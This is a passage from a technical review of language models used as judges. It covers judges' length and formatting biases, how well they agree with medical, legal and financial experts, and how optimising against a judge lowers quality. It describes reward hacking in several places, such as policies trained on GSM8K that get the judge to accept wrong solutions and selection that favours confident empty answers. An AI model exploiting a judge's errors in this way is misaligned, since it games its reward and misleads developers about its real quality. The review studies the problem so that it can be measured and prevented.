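Gemini 2.5 Pro appears unbiased in the first study and strongly biased in the second. The padded pairs isolate the effect of length better, though there are few of them, because in ordinary pairs length varies along with everything else about an answer. They are also closer to the conditions of training, where a policy can add padding freely. All five judges did recognise incomplete answers, preferring the full version in at least 88% of cases when Soumik cut an answer short.

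The last column compares the same content with and without markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. A preference for formatting was the largest bias for four of the five judges. It might reflect a real gain in readability, so Soumik had two people mark 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. Good headings do help the reader of a long report, so it is harder to tell a reasonable preference from a bias there.

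Judging each pair in both orders cancels a judge's bias toward the first or second answer, but not its bias toward length or formatting, because those stay with the answer when the order changes. Length and formatting also bias a judge that scores one answer at a time.

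## Testing a judge in specialist fields

A judge can misgrade even a short specialist answer because it may lack the knowledge to detect what is wrong. Suppose a patient asks whether isotretinoin, an acne drug, is an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she became pregnant. A three-sentence answer might explain correctly, in the right terms, that the drug is a form of vitamin A that reduces oil in the skin, but omit that it causes severe birth defects. The judge will mark the answer down only if it can detect the missing warning, which a doctor would have insisted on. False statements can be just as hard to detect, since an answer recommending an outdated treatment reads as fluently as one recommending a current treatment.

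The judges did little better than chance on the medical reviews in LongJudgeBench, but those answers averaged almost 5,000 tokens, so length may have contributed. Tests on short answers remove length as a possible explanation.

### Dietitians and psychologists

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert read 25 questions from their own field, each with one answer by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5-turbo, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to act as an expert. Ten lay users per field also took part.

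| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

Random choice would give 50%. The judge's figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each of the 25 questions counted once. If so, the expert instructions changed the result on one question per field, which is too few to show that the instructions help.

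These percentages are out of date because GPT-4 is several generations old, but the experts' reasons are still a useful guide to what a test should include. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the user a likely diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes did not stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often missed problems of this kind, and its explanations mostly repeated details from the question and the answers. It also tended to treat detailed answers as clear, whereas psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a client. However, GPT-4 gave its explanations after its verdicts, so the explanations may not reflect how it reached them.

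The high agreement with lay users may come from training, since developers mostly tune models on the preferences of people without specialist knowledge. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* also found that its judge was closer to generalists than to specialists.

Results from later comparisons are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Croxford and colleagues that found high agreement between judges and people on clinical summaries, a narrower task in which the judge can check the text against its source. Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them, and combining the judges helped little. Shi and colleagues found that more than 400 physicians rated real cases substantially differently from matched AI evaluators. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion,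 because a judge that agrees with clinicians about completeness may not agree with them about safety or the choice of treatment.

### Whole answers and single sentences

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked in *CQA-EVAL* whether physicians agree more when they mark an answer as a whole or one sentence at a time. They used 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, each answered by a physician, by GPT-4 and by Llama 3.1 405B. The answers were short, averaging 106 to 170 tokens. Six physicians took part, and three marked each answer in both ways.

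| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement when marking sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

The ranges cover two ways of scoring the sentence marks. Marking each sentence seems to help with correctness, where the evidence is usually in one place, but it makes things worse for relevance, which depends on the whole answer. Physicians agreed poorly about risks either way, perhaps because they had to decide what the answer should have said.

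The figures are values of Randolph's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what markers would reach by choosing at random, with every category equally likely. This makes the correctness result look stronger than it is. In the sentence setting, the average correctness rating was about 0.97 out of 1. Two physicians who each passed a random 97% of answers would agree 94% of the time, which gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 for a yes-or-no verdict. The high agreement may therefore mean only that nearly all the answers were correct, and it doesn't show that the physicians would notice the same error.

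The experts may also have been biased towards longer answers. They gave the physician-written answers, which were the shortest, 0.78 for correctness when marking whole answers and 0.99 when marking individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that markers mistook the models' longer explanations for greater correctness. If they are right, a judge that favours long answers could agree well with the experts because it shares their bias.

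The judge was GPT-4o, also an old model by now. On correctness and relevance, it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, and sometimes better. Telling it to mark sentence by sentence did not consistently help. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 did in dietetics and mental health, though it had a detailed codebook with definitions and examples, and it marked specific qualities instead of choosing an overall winner.

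### HealthBench and later medical rubrics

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues published in 2025, contains 48,562 physician-written criteria. To validate the model that grades the answers, its developers compared its verdicts on individual criteria with physicians' verdicts. Their measure, which most later medical benchmarks have adopted, is macro-F1. For the verdict "met", let $TP$ be the number of criteria that both the judge and the physician mark as met, $FP$ the number that only the judge does, and $FN$ the number that only the physician does. Then

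$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The same formula gives a second score for "not met", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 90% of criteria are met, a judge that marks every criterion as met has a kappa of zero. It scores 0.95 for "met" and zero for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant's developers used 6,853 of HealthBench's physician labels to choose among five judges. They looked separately at the criteria that physicians had marked as not met, because a lenient judge does well on the rest. They chose gpt-oss-120b, which was slightly stricter than the physicians.

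*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, includes a small check of its graders against the original English labels. On 52 cases with 852 physician labels, the graders reached a macro-F1 of 0.667 to 0.674. This was fairly close to the physicians' score against one another, which was only 0.728 because they often disagreed. The main grader scored much higher, about 0.85, against the Japanese project's own reference labels.

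*ClinConsensus* (2026) is a larger Chinese test, with 82,500 decisions for each of two groups of physicians. The first group was mostly residents, and the second was more senior.

| Judge | Macro-F1, 90 mostly junior physicians | Macro-F1, 45 senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Judge tuned for the task | 0.844 | 0.808 |

All three judges agreed less with the senior group. An untuned 8-billion-parameter model did at least as well as GPT-5.1, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge. Many of the hardest cases were plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug.

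The most favourable recent result comes from *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 judged answers by Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,797 criteria. Their agreement with a panel of physicians was between 0.81 and 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that falls less than Cohen's kappa when one verdict dominates. The judges agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the physicians. GPT-5 agreed with the physicians more on criteria that describe faults (0.92) than on criteria that describe merits (0.77), where the physicians gave credit more readily than GPT-5 did.

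### Law, finance and the limit that experts set

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 legal and financial questions with 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals. Two experts and three candidate judges marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of these questions.

| Marker | Cohen's kappa with experts | Macro-F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
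| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two best judges score slightly higher than the human expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1. They agree with an expert about as well as another expert does, but the experts agree only moderately with each other, so this doesn't make the judges' verdicts reliable.

A simple calculation shows how disagreement between experts limits what a test can prove. Across both of their fields, Szymanski and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other 73% of the time. Assume that every pair has a truly better answer, and that each expert independently identifies it with probability $a$. Two experts then agree with probability

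$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.73$$

which gives $a\approx 0.84$. A perfect judge would agree with any one expert only 84% of the time, because the expert would be wrong on the other pairs. A judge as accurate as the experts would get 73%. If a judge scored 78%, it might be more accurate than the experts, or it might share some of their mistakes, and the agreement figure can't tell these apart. To show that a judge is better than a single expert, a tester needs a better reference. Under the same assumptions, the majority verdict of three experts is right about 93% of the time. But if experts differ over what makes a good answer, then adding more of them won't reveal a correct one.

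Disagreement between experts limits how closely a judge can match their marks, but this limit matters much less where experts agree strongly. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each requiring a report of several pages. Specialists wrote the criteria and marked the answers. When two further specialists marked 1,127 of the same items, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two markers, was 0.912. Yet the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of only 79.2 out of 100. Disagreement between experts can explain little of that shortfall.

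Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 in physics and 82.6 in consulting, but 71.9 in finance and 70.2 in chemistry. No judge reached 74 in finance. An average over several fields can therefore hide a weakness in the field where a developer plans to use the judge. The test by Akyürek and colleagues also covers finance, but experts agreed far less in it, so agreement does not depend on the subject alone. The wording of the criteria may matter more. Experts can more easily agree on whether a report states that breaching a liquidity policy could harm a credit rating than on whether its advice is practical.

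### Wrong credit, criterion by criterion

To choose a judge for training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidates with the majority verdict of their panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The candidates graded answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the model the researchers planned to train, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. In the table, "wrong credit" means the judge marked a criterion as met and the panel did not, and "missed credit" means the reverse.

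| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Wrong credit, medical | Wrong credit, science | Missed credit, medical | Missed credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
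| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the wrong credits false positives, but their percentages are shares of all criteria. The false-positive rate is higher because it is a share of unmet criteria only. Other figures in their paper suggest that Qwen2.5-7B's medical answers met roughly 30% of the criteria before training. On that assumption, GPT-OSS-120B credits about 7% of unmet criteria, GPT-4o-mini 15% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 53%. About 15% of the credits GPT-OSS-120B gives would then be wrong, compared with 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 56% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

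When a judge only measures quality, false positives and false negatives partly cancel out in the average score. When it supplies a reward, false positives do more harm. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers, none of which meets a given criterion. If errors are independent, the judge will credit at least one answer about two-thirds of the time with a 7% false-positive rate, and more than nine times in ten with a 15% rate. If a vague phrase earned the credit, later answers will contain more such phrases, and the false-positive rate will rise above the one measured before training.

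Missed credit is usually less damaging than undeserved credit. If five of the 16 answers meet the criterion and the judge overlooks one, the other four are still rewarded. The policy can also earn credit more reliably by making the point more explicitly, which often improves the answer. Missed credit becomes serious when the judge always rejects a correct but unfamiliar approach, because training then discourages that approach. For criteria with negative weights, overlooking a match is usually the more damaging error, because a judge that misses a fault gives undeserved reward.

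The panel that defines these errors is made up of three models. Each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. However, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also compared the models with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 labels per field for answers by older GPT-4 models.

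| Model | Macro-F1 with medical experts | Macro-F1 with science experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The human labels confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge, but they do not show whether GPT-OSS-120B is better or worse than the panel. A physician might also accept some of the verdicts that the earlier table counts as wrong credits. By the panel's verdicts, GPT-OSS-120B gave slightly too much credit, whereas *MAM-AI* found it slightly stricter than physicians.

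## Why optimising a judge's score can lower quality

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Any procedure that favours high scores favours both kinds of answer, and as it becomes more selective, overrated answers can displace good ones.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest procedure of this sort and needs no training. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

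In this example, which uses invented numbers, 90% of a policy's answers to a prompt are mediocre, with a true quality of 5 out of 10, and 9% are good, with a quality of 8. The judge scores both kinds correctly. The other 1% are confident but nearly empty answers with a quality of 2, and the judge gives them a 9. The judge is therefore right about 99% of answers. Tiny differences in score within each kind break ties.

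The selected answer is mediocre only if all $n$ are, which has probability $0.9^n$. It is empty whenever at least one empty answer turns up, which has probability $1-0.99^n$. Otherwise it is good, so its average quality is

$$5(0.9^n)+8(0.99^n-0.9^n)+2(1-0.99^n)$$

| Answers, $n$ | KL divergence | Average judge score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.31 | 5.24 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 6.07 | 5.80 |
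| 16 | 1.84 | 7.59 | 6.55 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 8.47 | 5.15 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 8.92 | 2.46 |

When the judge picks from groups of up to about 17 answers, selection mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. In larger groups, it mostly replaces good answers with empty ones, because the judge always picks an empty answer if there is one, and 47% of groups of 64 and 92% of groups of 256 contain one. The judge's average score for the selected answers keeps rising as the groups get larger.

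The KL divergence in the table follows from how selection changes each answer's probability. If an answer scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the policy's answers, best-of-n makes it $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, because the other $n-1$ answers all have to score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

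The logarithms are natural, so the divergence is in nats. The formula does not depend on the judge, so the divergence is the same whether the judge is perfect or useless. It also grows slowly, from 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers to about 10 for 60,000.

Reinforcement learning selects among far fewer answers at a time, often 8 or 16, but each step samples from a policy that earlier steps have changed. If one step makes the empty answers slightly more common, the next group is more likely to contain one. Training can therefore make a rare answer the policy's usual one, whereas best-of-n can only choose among answers the starting policy writes.

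### The measured curves

Tracking this rise and fall with human raters would be expensive, because it takes many ratings at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies. They could then compute the gold score at any stage at almost no cost. Both the gold model and the proxies were scalar reward models, not prompted judges.

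Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In the reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ behaves much like training time. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Broadly, $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. The second form can't hold very close to $d=0$ because its slope is infinite there.

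Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, $a-2bd=0$, which gives

$$d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R^*=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

and for reinforcement learning, $a-b\log d-b=0$, which gives

$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R^*=b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With invented constants, the two curves look like this:

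| | Best-of-n, $a=1$, $b=0.25$ | Reinforcement learning, $a=0.5$, $b=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| KL divergence when the gain is gone | 16 nats | 148 nats |

In the best-of-n column, the peak comes at about 148 answers, but choosing from 16 gives 90% of the peak gain. A developer would lose the whole gain only by choosing from about 24 million. In the other column, lowering $b$ by 10% moves the peak from 20 nats to 35, so a small error in fitting the constants causes a large error in the predicted stopping point.

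Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

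Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, much like stopping early, and widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

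Random error in the proxy can't explain the downward bend. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. An answer with proxy score $s$ then has an expected quality of

$$s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, but quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall only if the error depends on the answer in some other way. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

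These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For one riddle ("What is full of holes but still holds water?"), best-of-10 selected "A sponge", best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, and best-of-30,000 selected a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, the usual answer, so it made mistakes too. Optimisation can also exploit the gold model's mistakes, but this experiment could not detect the resulting loss of quality because it used the gold model's score as the measure of quality.

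### Later laws, and judges that write out reasoning

The decline in quality also occurs with direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found similar declines at high KL divergence, often before training had gone through the data once (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024).

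*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes a simpler law and tests it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. While $K$ is the smaller term, performance grows in proportion to $d$, as it does near the start of the best-of-n curve. It levels off once $K$ passes $\log M$, up to a constant factor. Doubling the useful divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million, and this raises performance by only about 40%. The formula describes a plateau, not a fall, so it can show when further optimisation stops paying but not how much harm it does.

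Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) provide the main evidence on judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose between pieces of creative writing. They then trained policies on the judges' choices using online DPO, a direct alignment algorithm that keeps collecting new pairs from the policy. They used a fixed 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold measure and converted its comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

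Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold labels more often on a fixed test set than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Some reasoning judges also trained better policies partway through their own training than later, when they were more accurate. Larger judges helped substantially, even when they were already larger than the policy.

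The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by imitating labelled examples, so the comparison cannot establish whether reasoning itself makes a judge a worse reward. A limited follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues call their fitted curves descriptive, so developers do not yet have a tested law for predicting when a policy trained against a reasoning judge will peak. Still, accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to which judge would produce the better policy.

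### Errors among the highest-scored answers

One reason accuracy can mislead is that it treats all errors alike, whereas optimisation depends mostly on the answers with the highest scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive this from the standard training objective, the average proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises it, $\pi_r$, reweights the starting policy $\pi_0$ according to each answer's score:

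$$\pi_r(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that scores 1.0 gains 148 times as much weight as one that scores 0.5. A judge that ranks two poor answers in the wrong order therefore does little harm, because the trained policy will rarely produce either.

To get an exact result, Zhang and colleagues assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the starting policy. They also assume that the proxy score is a function $f$ of true quality and has the same even spread, so the judge may put answers in the wrong order but still uses the whole scale. The KL divergence then depends only on $\beta$, and the trained policy's average quality is

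$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)}$$

Consider two judges with opposite faults. One reverses the order of answers within the worse half and is otherwise correct. The other reverses the order within the better half. Each misorders a pair only when both answers come from its bad half, which happens for a quarter of random pairs, so both have an accuracy of 75%. The formula gives these results for $\beta=0.1$, where the KL divergence is 1.3 nats in every row:

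| Judge | Accuracy on random pairs | Average quality, $\beta=0.1$ | Limit as $\beta$ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Reverses the worse half | 75% | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Reverses the better half | 75% | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The starting policy's average quality is 0.5. With the judge that ranks the better half of answers in reverse order, weakening the penalty first raises average quality to about 0.63, then lowers it back towards 0.5. This reproduces the rise and fall in the measured curves even though every score stays between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a judge that correctly orders only the best 40% of answers can be nearly as good as a perfect one, and they therefore argue for refining rubrics on pairs of excellent answers.

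Assuming that quality is evenly spread is fairly harmless if quality means rank among the policy's answers, since ranks are always evenly spread. Assuming that the score depends only on true quality is much less realistic. Two equally good answers would then always get the same score, so the judge couldn't prefer padding or formatting. The formula also describes the policy that exactly maximises the objective, which a real training run may never reach. The theory gives good reason to test judges on pairs of strong answers, but it can't predict which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit first.

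### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, where the proxy is more reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely if a few answers get enormous undeserved rewards. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every positive $c$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but the normal distribution is not.

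The proof constructs a policy that exploits such a tail. Suppose the average reward starts at zero and the policy goes on writing its usual answers, except that with probability $10/t$ it writes one whose reward exceeds $t$. This raises the average reward by roughly 10 or more, whatever the value of $t$. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{P(U>t)}$$

where $P(U>t)$ is the starting policy's chance of writing such an answer. If that chance falls as $t^{-3}$, the cost is 0.16 nats for $t=1{,}000$ and 0.0003 nats for $t=1{,}000{,}000$. If it falls as $e^{-t}$, the cost stays close to 10 nats in both cases. With a heavy tail, the policy can therefore collect as much proxy reward as it likes for almost no KL divergence. When true quality is itself light-tailed, the policy's average quality then ends up no better than the starting model's, because nearly all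 its answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

This result doesn't require the error to be independent of quality, but it shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. A companion theorem shows that true quality can grow without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and that quality has no upper bound. Independence is the least plausible of these conditions, since a judge's errors usually depend on features that also affect quality.

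A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Scores from 0 to 9 and rubric rewards between 0 and 1 are bounded, so catastrophic Goodhart matters more for scalar reward models with no fixed maximum. But a judge with bounded scores can still give its top score to a bad answer, and according to the tail theory, that is enough for quality to fall.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, both for random token sequences and for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. A search for sequences with unusually high reward found nothing worth exploiting. A model trained to write the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible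 sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

If rewards are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent. They give an example in which a judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to lucky middling answers. However strict the selection, average quality settles at the top of the middling range instead of growing. (They give the limit as the overall average, but their assumptions put it one standard deviation higher.)

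### A test with known answers

Gold reward models can make the same mistakes as the proxies they train, so a test with known answers gives clearer evidence. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with numerical answers. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution, but not the known answer, and judged only whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no". A program measured true accuracy by comparing the policy's final number with the known answer.

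The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which Wang trained with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty. Every few steps, Wang tested them on 200 problems kept out of training, always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The table shows the seven judges that Wang paired with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started with an accuracy of 0.33. The AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

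| Judge | AUC before training | Share of answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.09 |

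During training against the 3B Qwen judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. At the end, at least 73% of the answers it accepted were wrong, a minimum that assumes it accepted every correct answer. At the start, this judge would have ranked a correct answer above a wrong one five times out of six.

Wang repeated the training with the known answers as the reward, to test whether the method could improve accuracy when the reward was correct. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The smaller policy gained 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), which is compatible with no gain. The judge is therefore a plausible cause of the larger policy's failure to improve, but the smaller policy might not have improved in such a short run even with a correct reward. The smaller policy's losses are stronger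 evidence of the judge's effect, because at step 150 it still scored 0.32 on the original 200 problems when trained on the known answers, compared with 0.25 under the 3B judge. The known-answer control had only two runs per policy.

These results differ from Gao and colleagues' curves, in which optimising against the proxy first raised the gold score and then lowered it, so a developer with a good gold measure could have stopped near the peak. In Wang's study, none of the 12 judge-policy pairs gained more than 0.04 in average held-out accuracy at any step, which is about one standard error for 200 problems. Small gains remain possible, but early stopping would mainly have prevented losses, so Wang does not describe the result as over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense.

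The distinction depends partly on how one samples the answers. During training, the policy samples at random, and the accuracy of those samples rose before falling in 11 of the 12 pairs. With the 3B judge and the smaller policy, it rose from 0.24 to 0.39 within 40 steps. A decent judge should raise accuracy at first. If the 3B judge's AUC of 0.844 also holds among answers to a single problem, choosing the higher-scored of two samples would raise accuracy from 0.24 to about 0.37.

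Wang examined checkpoints from four of the rising pairs at step 50. Random samples had mostly become more like the policy's most probable answers, and Wang detected no change in how often those most probable answers were correct. The same happened when the reward came from known answers. A developer who watched only the accuracy of training samples could mistake this shift for new mathematical ability.

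The wrong answers that judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one, the larger policy had to add up the pictures that three people drew. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution. Wang had a language-model agent classify 220 accepted wrong answers by their first error. The most common error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step (127 answers), followed by arithmetic mistakes (54) and misread quantities (28).

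Training the smaller policy against the 3B judge raised the judge's false-positive rate on that policy's answers from 27% to 86%. Padding doesn't explain why wrong answers were accepted, because in nearly all the pairs they were no longer than rejected ones. For at least one problem, the policy already wrote fluent wrong solutions of this kind before training, and the judge accepted one of them.

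### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

Wang tested the common view that a judge fails when the policy is too capable for it, which implies that the gap in ability between the two should determine how badly training goes wrong. He compared this with the simpler idea that the judge's own quality matters most. He measured the depth of hacking, which is how far the false-positive rate had risen late in training, as a fraction of the distance from its initial value to 100%.

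Policies fooled better judges less deeply. The rank correlation between depth and the judge's initial AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), while the correlation between depth and the gap was only −0.30, with an interval that included zero. One direct comparison also contradicts the gap explanation. The 0.5B policy with the 3B judge had a larger gap in the judge's favour than the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, yet it fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. Still, 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, since the interval for the difference between the correlations just reaches zero.

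Within each model family, policies fooled the larger judge less deeply, but size did not reliably predict how deeply a judge was fooled across families. Against judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the smaller policy reached a depth of 0.37 with Qwen, 0.67 with Llama and 0.85 with OLMo.

Wang did not test a policy that was clearly more capable than its judge. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the judges at most 8 billion. The judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, on short answers to a single kind of problem, and each pair had only two to four runs. The link with AUC may also fail for fine-tuned judges. Wang cites work by Huang and colleagues in which policies still exploited more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially after fine-tuning.

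## Results of training against whole-answer judges

Wang's judges only had to check the final number in a maths solution. Liu and colleagues trained policies on a broad mix of ordinary user requests, using a judge that gave each answer one overall score.

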